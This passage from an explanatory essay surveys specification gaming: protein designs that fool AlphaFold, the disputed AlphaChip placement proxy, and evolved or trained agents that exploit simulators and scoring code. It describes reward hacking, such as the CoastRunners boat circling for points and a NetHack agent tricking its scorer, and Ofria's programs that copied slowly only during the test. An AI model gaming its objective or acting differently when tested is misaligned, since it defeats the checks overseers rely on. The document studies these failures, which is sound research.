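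AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å. Boltz-2, another co-folding model, placed 53%, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein using approximate physics, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on ligands unlike those in its training data as on familiar ones, which is evidence that it hadn't simply memorized the answers. But up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures, public before the models' training cutoffs, may have helped it.

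Some ligands change the shape of Mac1 when they bind. AlphaFold 3 predicted one such change in only 4 of 19 cases and a larger one in none of 20, but it often put the ligand in the right place. Kim and colleagues see this as further evidence that co-folding models learn patterns of interaction rather than the underlying physics.

All the Mac1 ligands did bind, so the team used molecules that chemists had already tested against three other proteins to see whether the models could tell binders from non-binders. The table gives the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, so 50% is no better than guessing.

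| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | DOCK3.7 score | Boltz-2 predicted affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 56.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 60.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46.4% | about 71% | about 71% |

The comparison favours DOCK3.7 because docking had selected the molecules. Even so, AlphaFold 3's confidence score poorly predicted whether a molecule binds. This is unsurprising because the score estimates how accurate a predicted position is, and a molecule that doesn't bind has no true position.

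Confidence was more useful for its intended purpose. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested the co-folding model Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of receptors, a major class of drug targets, from families missing from its training data. It predicted the receptors' cores well, but its top-ranked ligand position was within 2.5 Å of the true one only 37% of the time. When its confidence in the interface was above 0.95, the position was right in more than three-quarters of cases. Physics-based docking corrected 45 of 84 predictions that had the right pocket but the wrong position. (Some of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software.)

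### Hallucinated proteins

In all these tests people chose the inputs, and AlphaFold only made predictions. Designers of new proteins often reverse the problem. They fix the kind of structure they want and search for a sequence that AlphaFold predicts will form it, which makes AlphaFold's confidence the objective of a second optimizer.

In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) wanted to design proteins in which several identical chains join in a symmetrical ring. They started from a random sequence and made random changes, much as STOKE does with machine code. The objective combined AlphaFold 2's confidence scores, pLDDT and pTM, with a measure of symmetry. Within a few hundred steps, most of the successful searches had found a sequence that AlphaFold confidently predicted would form a symmetrical assembly.

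The team chose 150 high-scoring designs and put the genes for them into bacteria. Hardly any yielded a useful amount of dissolved protein. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the right number of chains and the expected internal structure. This was specification gaming, because the search had achieved high scores without producing working proteins, although the designers had not expected it and the search had no intention. Wicky and colleagues suspected they had produced "adversarial sequences", which have unrealistic physical properties even though AlphaFold predicts their structures confidently.

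They kept the predicted backbones, discarded the sequences and used a second neural network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new ones. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues had trained it on the reverse of AlphaFold's task, predicting which residue belongs at each position of a given backbone (*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, 2022). On natural backbones it recovers 52.4% of the original residues, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, the standard physics-based software.

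| Laboratory result | AlphaFold's sequences | ProteinMPNN's sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median yield of dissolved protein, per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Produced in large amounts | Virtually none | 71 |
| Size consistent with the design | – | 50 |
| Right number of chains on a stricter test | None confirmed | At least 21 |

The team also obtained crystal structures of seven redesigned proteins, which matched the designs with a median deviation of 0.6 Å. The search against AlphaFold had therefore found good shapes but produced bad sequences for them. *AlphaDesign*, which describes another method of designing proteins with AlphaFold, calls redesigning the sequence "a crucial ingredient" of success.

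### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

AlphaFold's accuracy figures come from proteins that fold, but most sequences tried in a search don't. Suppose, hypothetically, that AlphaFold gives a high score to every sequence that folds and to one in 10,000 that don't. Among 10,000 natural proteins, of which perhaps 100 don't fold, even one false high score would be unlikely. But if only one random sequence in a billion folds, a billion random sequences would include one correct high score and about 100,000 false ones.

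A directed search can do worse than random sampling because it keeps changes that raise the score, whether they make the protein more stable or AlphaFold's estimate less accurate. The training data do little to prevent this, because the PDB has so little about proteins that fail to fold. The mutation experiments point to a related problem. If AlphaFold predicts the same structure after disruptive changes to a sequence, its score does little to steer a search away from them.

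A useful protein also has to dissolve in water, and bacteria have to be able to make it, but pLDDT and pTM, the scores in the objective, measure neither. Like the unconstrained variables in Russell's argument, these properties can take extreme values if that helps the score. The team could hardly measure the shapes of proteins that didn't dissolve, so it is hard to know how much of the failure came from this omission and how much from AlphaFold's errors about folding. However, a second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, did not give high confidence scores to most of the original sequences, but did to nearly all of ProteinMPNN's. RoseTTAFold doesn't measure solubility either, so AlphaFold had probably been overconfident about the folding itself.

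ProteinMPNN's sequences were less likely to exploit errors in AlphaFold because AlphaFold's checks did not influence which sequences ProteinMPNN generated. There were also fewer chances of hitting on an error, since AlphaFold checked only 24 to 48 sequences for each backbone, compared with hundreds during the original search.

The same predictor can therefore work well as a filter. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that success rates rose nearly 10-fold when AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold screened designs proposed by physics-based software. The software had not optimized its designs against either network, so it had no tendency to produce sequences that the networks would overrate.

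### Binders that work

Much current design work aims at *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target and could be useful as drugs. Older physics-based methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. In *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025) report laboratory success rates of 10% to 100% for BindCraft, which searches directly against AlphaFold 2. Some of its binders made antibodies in patients' samples react less to birch allergen, and others altered the activity of the gene-editing protein Cas9.

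BindCraft builds the lessons of the hallucinated rings into its procedure, which *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* sets out in three steps:

1. It searches for a binder using the version of AlphaFold 2 trained on complexes of several proteins.
2. A version of ProteinMPNN rewrites the binder's sequence everywhere except where it touches the target.
3. The single-protein version of AlphaFold 2, which never trained on complexes, predicts the result again, and BindCraft discards designs that fail this or other checks.

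The residues that touch the target still come from the search, and they often work. Searching against a predictor can evidently succeed, at least when other programs rewrite the rest of the protein and check the result. Success also depends on the target. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, other researchers used BindCraft without adjustments to design short protein fragments. They got strong binders for two sites on cancer-related proteins but detected no binding for PD-1/PD-L1, a target of cancer immunotherapy.

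Most designs across the field still fail. Laboratory tests had confirmed 391 binders (11%) in a collection of 3,532 designs against 13 targets that Anthropic used to compare filters. The designs came from different methods and targets, so this rate is a rough guide and doesn't show how well any one method works.

Scoring designs with more predictors helps less than one might hope. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used several predictors to rank a large set of older designs that laboratories had tested without first filtering them through AlphaFold. The true binders in each predictor's top 1% were largely different, and only a small fraction appeared on several lists. Requiring all the predictors to agree will therefore discard most of the good designs, while accepting any design that one predictor ranks highly gives a search more errors to exploit.

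Better predictors can catch some mistakes that earlier ones missed. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody fragment that attached to the intended part of a coronavirus protein but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold 3, which came out after the design work, predicts the orientation observed in the experiment, so using it as a filter would have eliminated the design. Instead, the laboratory caught the error before anyone could use the antibody as a drug.

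## Chip placement at Google

Chip designers can have a layout evaluated in days, which is far too slow for a learning algorithm that needs tens of thousands of evaluations. Google therefore trained its algorithm on a rough score that takes milliseconds to compute and left the slow checks for the end. The method, which Google now calls AlphaChip, has laid out parts of several generations of its AI processors, known as TPUs. It also started a long dispute over whether it works better than older methods.

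### The task

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, each with its own job. Most of a block's components are *standard cells*, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. A block may also contain a few hundred *macros*, which are much larger and mostly hold memory. Placement means deciding where all of these go. Software places standard cells well because they are small enough to treat as points. Macros are harder to place, and experts usually did it by hand.

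Signals in the finished block must arrive on time, and engineers track both how late the latest signal is and the total lateness of all late signals. The wires also need enough room, and the block should use little power and area.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes engineers placing a chip's components, waiting up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, and repeating this for months. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations would take one machine 82 years.

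### A score that takes milliseconds

AlphaChip therefore maximizes a proxy:

*R* = −wirelength − *λ* × congestion − *γ* × density

The wirelength term estimates a wire's length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around all the points the wire connects. If a wire connects points at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 9. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so the real wire can't be shorter than the estimate, but it will be longer if it has to go around something.

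Congestion estimates how much wiring must pass through the most crowded 10% of the grid squares. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. The *Nature* paper set both *λ* and *γ* to 0.01. It also set a hard limit on density, so the program can't put a macro in any square where density would go above 0.6. This limit is a small safeguard, because a search for short wires would otherwise tend to squeeze everything together.

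The formula does not include timing or power, which matter a great deal to the designers. Mirhoseini and colleagues relied on the fact that shorter wires generally carry signals faster and use less power.

During training, a neural network places the macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns. It gets no reward until it has placed the last one. A quick program then treats the wires as springs to find rough positions for clusters of standard cells, and the formula gives the score. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely. The team first trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it for up to six more hours on each new block.

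Google's researchers reported that the resulting layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested the network on five TPU blocks it had not seen before and compared its layouts with human ones that had taken months. The latest signal was less late in the network's layout on all five blocks. On the first, for example, it was 84 picoseconds late, compared with 136 in the human layout. The network's layouts had worse total lateness on three of the five blocks, and their power was better on three and worse on two, so "comparable" is a fair description.

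The paper also compared AlphaChip with two automatic methods. RePlAce, an academic program, produced unusable layouts for three of the five blocks because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too congested. *Simulated annealing* is a random search like STOKE's, except that it becomes less likely to accept a worse layout as it runs. On average, its layouts had 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's.

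### After the placement

AlphaChip's final output is only a set of macro positions. Google's engineers move each macro slightly to line up with the power grid, then give the layout to commercial design software. The software places the standard cells properly, plans the wiring and calculates timing, power and congestion in far more detail than the proxy does.

The design of the TPU described in the *Nature* paper then went to an outside company, which routed every wire, built the network that distributes the clock signal, and made further improvements. Software also checks the finished geometry against the manufacturer's *design rules*, such as the minimum gap between two wires. When a layout fails at one of these stages, engineers can adjust it, try another, or ask the people who wrote the block's logic to change that logic.

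The production process also used simulated annealing, one of the rival methods. After AlphaChip had placed the macros, simulated annealing reduced the wirelength by a further 1.07% on average, mainly by improving the macros' orientation. Google later replaced this step with a faster one.

### The dispute

Google published its code in January 2022, but outsiders could not obtain the TPU blocks, and the code did not include every part in readable form. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the missing parts of the code and tested the method on three public chip designs, each in two manufacturing technologies.

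Simulated annealing got a better proxy score than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter final wiring in five, but Google's method had less total lateness in four. Commercial software from Cadence produced shorter wiring in all six cases, and human experts did better overall on the two larger designs. Cheng's annealing was stronger than the version in the *Nature* paper because it could make more kinds of moves, started from two different arrangements, and ran 320 searches in parallel for 12.5 hours.

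Igor Markov, a chip design specialist, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023). He argued that errors in the *Nature* paper substantially undermined its integrity and that Google's method performed worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He relied on Cheng's results and on an unpublished internal Google paper that reported a stronger version of annealing.

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper saying that it was investigating, and began a second round of peer review. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, named the method AlphaChip and released the weights of a trained network. Markov told Communications of the ACM that some of the original deficiencies remained. In November 2024 the magazine published a version of his critique, *Reevaluating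 Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, in which he says that Google withheld critical steps and most of the data needed to reproduce its results.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng's team had not run their method properly:

- It skipped the training on other blocks, which they compared to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, a public processor design, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach what a trained one could do in six.
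- It used 26 processes to generate practice layouts instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16.
- It stopped training too early.
- Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, whereas Google's used technology below 7 nanometres, where wiring problems are different.

They rejected all accusations of misconduct and quoted a *Nature* editor's conclusion that "there is little that actually needs correcting". They also revealed that Markov was an author of the unpublished paper, and that a Google committee had found that its experiments did not support its claims.

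Nearly everyone involved had a stake in the outcome. Goldie and her colleagues were defending their own invention, and they note that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Cheng and Kahng had helped to create RePlAce, which AlphaChip claimed to beat. (Kahng had also written the commentary welcoming the *Nature* paper.)

Cheng's team answered most of the technical complaints in an updated assessment, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's released network, ran 256 practice processes, doubled the length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept eight GPUs, citing Google's good results with that number. They again found that annealing and human experts beat AlphaChip by statistically significant margins, and that annealing used far less computing than AlphaChip.

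Pre-training helped less than Google had claimed. On three versions of Ariane, a network starting from scratch reached a good layout about as fast as a pre-trained one. But on an enlarged version with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained network succeeded. Annealing still scored better than the pre-trained network.

The new tests also resolved one criticism in Google's favor. In 2023 the team had found that AlphaChip's wiring was up to 10% longer without information from a layout that commercial software had already made. The *Nature* paper had not mentioned using this information. With the newer code, removing it made little difference, as Goldie and colleagues had reported from their own test.

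### Does AlphaChip beat its rivals?

The evidence is now fairly strong that AlphaChip does not beat well-tuned annealing on public designs. Cheng's team knew of no outside group that had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025.

Google's evidence comes from its own chips. In May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on four, with three ties. It beat a second program on 15 blocks and lost on one, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts. Goldie and colleagues say that licence agreements prevent them from publishing comparisons with the commercial programs, so outsiders have to take those results on trust.

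Google also kept using the method. By its own count, it sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, followed by seven in its Axion processors. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its research paper. That seems unlikely, since a worse TPU would hurt Google far more than an embarrassing paper, and Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. But this record doesn't show that annealing or newer commercial software would have done worse on the same blocks.

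These findings are compatible, because AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks, which resemble its training data and for which Google chose the settings, but poorly elsewhere. Google appears to get usable layouts from it, though it does not appear to be generally better than older methods.

### How well the proxy tracks the finished chip

Whether AlphaChip beats annealing is a separate question from whether its proxy leads to bad layouts. Both methods optimize the same proxy, so if annealing optimizes it better, any fault in the proxy should affect annealing's layouts at least as much.

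To test the proxy, Cheng's team took 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with good proxy scores and ran each through the rest of the design process. They repeated this with 30 layouts in the updated assessment. They measured how well the proxy scores agreed with the final results using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares layouts two at a time. The correlation is +1 if the layout with the better proxy score always has the better final result, −1 if it never does, and 0 if the score is no better than a coin toss. Without ties, a correlation of *τ* means that the better proxy score goes to the better layout in a fraction (1 + *τ*)/2 of pairs.

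| Final measure | Correlation, 2023 | Correlation, 2025 | Pairs ranked correctly, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wiring | 0.257 | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.048 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Lateness of the latest signal | 0.200 | 0.051 | 53% |
| Total lateness | 0.048 | 0.090 | 55% |

In the larger sample, the proxy predicts wirelength and power somewhat but is almost useless for predicting timing. With only 15 layouts, even the 2023 figure of 0.257 could easily be chance.

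Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 test left out all layouts with poor scores. Both tests had such a cutoff, and the complaint is reasonable because a proxy may distinguish terrible layouts from good ones even if it can't rank the good ones. But a strong optimizer spends the end of its search among layouts with good scores, so the correlation there determines whether the last stretch of optimization is useful. Goldie and colleagues also say that the congestion and density weights probably needed adjusting for 45-nanometre technology, and that another team found that similar proxies do track final results.

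Comparing different methods on one design reveals a larger mismatch. These are the 2023 results for the 45-nanometre version of MemPool, the largest design:

| Method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wiring (m) | Power (W) | Latest signal (ps late) | Design-rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, not pre-trained | 1.253 | 123.3 | 2.76 | 69 | 5,000 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.489 | 125.7 | 2.81 | 124 | 45,000 |
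| Cadence | 1.571 | 102.9 | 2.59 | 20 | 0 |
| Human expert | 1.733 | 107.6 | 2.64 | 49 | 0 |
| AutoDMP (Nvidia) | 1.782 | 111.0 | 2.66 | 115 | 31,000 |

The two methods with the best proxy scores had the longest wiring and used the most power. Goldie and colleagues point out that training on this design had clearly not finished, but more training would mainly have improved a proxy score that was already the best in the table.

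A layout with thousands of design-rule violations can't be manufactured, so these results come closer than any others in the dispute to a perverse solution. But AutoDMP had the worst proxy score and still produced more violations than Google's method, so good proxy scores can't fully explain the violations. MemPool is also unusually difficult. When the researchers took a working layout and shuffled macros of the same size among their positions, the design software could not finish any of the shuffled layouts. In the other five cases, every completed layout was free of violations.

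Most of the proxy's failures were therefore layouts that worked but had longer wires and used more power than necessary. One reason is that the goals it omits mostly don't compete with the ones it includes. Shortening a wire often improves its timing as well, whereas in the √*a* example, every unit for *a* eventually had to come from *b*. The density limit also rules out some of the extreme layouts that a search for short wires might otherwise reach.

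AlphaChip produced at least one odd-looking arrangement, with macros in a ring around the standard cells. Mirhoseini and colleagues found that this shortened the wiring, so the arrangement served its purpose, as Move 37 did.

### Late checks and what they cost

Google can use such a loose proxy because a layout must also pass the timing, congestion and design-rule checks, which use much more detailed models, before it goes into a chip. STOKE similarly used a rough score to guide its search and a prover to determine what to accept.

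AlphaChip trains on thousands of proxy scores, but the design software checks only its finished layouts. Running these slow checks only a few times also makes them harder to game, just as AlphaFold is more reliable as a filter than as the target of a search.

When the proxy scores bad layouts highly, engineers waste time checking them. Suppose one in five high-scoring layouts meets the timing limits, and the proxy score doesn't distinguish these from the rest. Engineers would have to check five layouts on average to find one that passes. At 72 hours each, checking them one at a time would take 15 days. A proxy that raised the success rate to one in two would cut this to six days. If no layout passes, the engineers have to change the proxy's weights or place the macros by hand.

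A proxy can also mislead without causing any check to fail. Timing and design rules are pass-or-fail checks that rule out unusable chips, but a layout can pass them and still use 5% more power than another layout that the search never proposed. Engineers need a comparison to notice the difference, so Google's practice of ranking AlphaChip's layouts against human ones was useful.

Researchers have not found a replacement for the proxy that takes little computation. *DiversePlace* (2026), a paper from November, explains that learning-based methods commonly still optimize estimated wirelength because the final measures take too much computation to use during training. *See it to Place it* (2026), which uses AI models that understand images to improve layouts, also optimizes estimated wirelength because the full process can take weeks on realistic designs. Its researchers ran four designs through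 to detailed routing at the end, but some of their averages cover two layouts instead of three because the software could not route the third.

One compromise is to use several proxies, each slower to compute than the last. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for placement methods, first measures wirelength between macros alone, then wirelength with the standard cells in place, which takes much longer but is more closely related to the final result, and finally power, performance and area. Another approach is to learn the score from layouts made by human experts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes this as better suited to the problem, since nobody yet knows exactly how a placement's features determine the chip's quality. A learned score could include things that experts care about but can't write down. It would also be another neural network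 for the search to exploit, so engineers would still need the slow checks.

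## Exploited simulators

AlphaChip's designers used a substitute score that was faster to compute. Researchers who train simulated robots and creatures often substitute a simulator for the physical world, because the search needs many trials and a simulator can run them much faster than real time. If an error in the simulator's physics raises the score, the search can use it like any real physical law.

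*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such errors and other surprises from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score each candidate in a population with a *fitness function* (another name for the objective) and fill the next generation mostly with altered copies of the best.

### Tall creatures and free energy

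In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures out of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, turning the potential energy of a tall body into speed. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to collapse before he began measuring.

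In a later experiment, Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some became motionless towers, so he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower can't raise. This first repair failed. The search produced a long pole with a few large blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung its foot up into the air, and its score was almost ten times as good.

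The simulated physics was not to blame for any of this. Sims's swimming creatures, however, exploited an error in the physics itself. His simulator advanced time in small steps by Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. The method works well for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

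1 + (*ωh*)²

where *ω* is the rate of oscillation and *h* is the length of the step. If *ωh* is 0.01, the energy grows by about 11% over 1,000 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows about 21,000-fold. Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the spurious energy drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, bred to jump, knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims patched these errors, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

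Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. Their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells to save computing, and the search reduced the robots to a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them back out, and repeated pushes made the robot vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, changed how the simulator chose its time step, and damped contact with the ground.

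### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying computer programs evolve when mutations are frequent, and he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

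Copying rates held steady, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else. They did not need to understand that it was a test, because Ofria's filter deleted any faster mutants that behaved the same way everywhere and left those that behaved differently during the test.

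He then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

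### Hide-and-seek and the boat race

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, the hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Like AlphaZero, the agents learned by self-play, and their objective was just as exact.

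After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers thought this would be the last development. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move both. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

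Baker and colleagues count this "box surfing" as one of six stages of strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection with 26 more stories, classifies it as an exploit of a flawed environment. Both descriptions are fair. The researchers wanted to see what competition would produce, and box surfing was an interesting result, but it would not have worked on a real robot.

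The hiders also found less desirable strategies, such as pushing a ramp through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't reach it. In an early version without boundaries, they picked up an object to hide behind and ran away forever. Dharna and colleagues say the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's announcement, says it happened only in rare cases. The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for straying too far.

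OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. This did not exploit any error in the physics. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

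The points were a proxy for racing well, but no one could have told from the scoring rule alone how bad a proxy they were. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places.

### Circuits that used the laboratory

Testing every candidate in real hardware avoids the errors of a simulator. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did this with a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. He wanted a circuit, built from 100 logic cells in a corner of the chip, that would output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock to time the waves. Each cell reacted within 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasted 200,000 times as long.

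The fitness score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had noticed that a useless circuit connecting the input straight to the output would earn a small score because of slight measurement effects, and that the search would get stuck there. He adjusted the formula so that this circuit scored zero.

After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly using only 32 cells. Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip. It was the tone detector Thompson had asked for, but it could not have been mass-produced.

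Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, in this case at 25 kHz. They gave it ten transistors and no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

fitness = *a* + *k* (*f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ)(25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency in hertz, and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal. The score rewarded strength even if the output was only noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate and the search needed somewhere to start.

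Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radios that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The equipment sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

Half of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency, but a few of these stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only with the oscilloscope connected, because current flowed to ground through it.

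### Why exact rules were not enough

Hide-and-seek and chess are both closed domains. A simulated chess game is still a real chess game, but a physics simulator only represents the physical world, however exact it is, so a strategy the code allows may be physically impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore see the underlying problem as a failure of abstraction rather than the individual bug.

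CoastRunners shows a different mismatch. The agent played the real game and would have scored just as well on any computer. The researchers wanted it to race, but it could score points without racing.

Dharna and colleagues note that simulators are increasingly neural networks trained to predict what happens next. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game Doom, where the agent had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that made fireballs fizzle out or stopped the monsters from shooting. These movements took the network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions were wrong, much as the search for new proteins found sequences that AlphaFold scored too highly. Programmers can't fix such errors by correcting a line of code, as they can with a collision bug in a hand-written simulator.

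### Randomness and real trials

Researchers can patch each exploit as they find it, as Sims did. They can also vary the conditions during training, so that a strategy that relies on one accidental detail stops working. Random jitter in the forces, for example, should break a trick that needs two corners to meet at an exact angle. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated, so the animals ate every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

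Randomization helps only with conditions that the researchers think to vary. Baker and colleagues randomized the rooms and the numbers of boxes and agents. With less variety, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy. But agents could push themselves through the air in every game, so this variety did not discourage box surfing. Thompson shuffled his test tones for every circuit, but he used one chip in one room. Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that become narrowly specialized because they live in unchanging habitats.

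A third remedy is to test simulated solutions on a real machine and use the results to choose among them. Cully and colleagues (2015), whose work Lehman and colleagues describe, wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg or motor. They first used a simulator to find the fastest gait for each of many combinations of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. When they damaged the real robot, it tested some of these gaits and used the results to choose what to try next. It found a working gait in under two minutes.

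The simulator supplied only suggestions, so its errors led to just a few bad trials on the robot. Real trials can also miss problems, as they did with the radio circuits, and they can damage equipment. Dharna and colleagues describe a fusion controller that held the plasma steady but strained the reactor. A result is more trustworthy if it also holds on a second machine in a different room.

### How common exploits are and who notices them

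Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90, and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Neither this collection, its sequel, nor the DeepMind list includes a count of the projects in which nothing odd happened. Bird and Layzell provide a rare count, 10 successes in 20 runs, but it covers one unusually difficult task.

There is also an opposite bias, toward underreporting exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers normally report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so most exploits are never published. OpenAI said that agents in its own work find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics "quite often". So exploits are probably routine during development, and researchers usually remove them before anyone relies on the result.

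None of these cases did serious harm, and many were obvious to anyone who watched. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and became suspicious when it almost immediately got near-perfect scores on a problem he had expected to be hard. The software was applying forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero, which it scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

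People may have noticed these exploits because the tasks were simple. Anyone can see that a creature has fallen over, but Dharna and colleagues warn that people may be unable to judge systems that know more than they do. Two of the collected cases already suggest this problem. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeons of NetHack. It succeeded 40% of the time, which looked like a breakthrough on its own because earlier methods had often failed. The researchers then examined its games and found that it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. This made monsters appear on screen as other, randomly chosen characters, and the scoring code accepted a monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole.

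The other case comes from geophysics. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. They scored each arrangement by a standard criterion in the field and were delighted with the results. But an expert who saw the chaotic piles of rock the algorithm had proposed said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

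## Optimizers that run physical equipment within fixed limits

When Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited an error in the simulated physics, he could fix the error and start again. An optimizer in charge of a cooling plant or a fusion reactor might damage the equipment before anyone noticed. Engineers therefore often keep such an optimizer within fixed limits, called a safety envelope.

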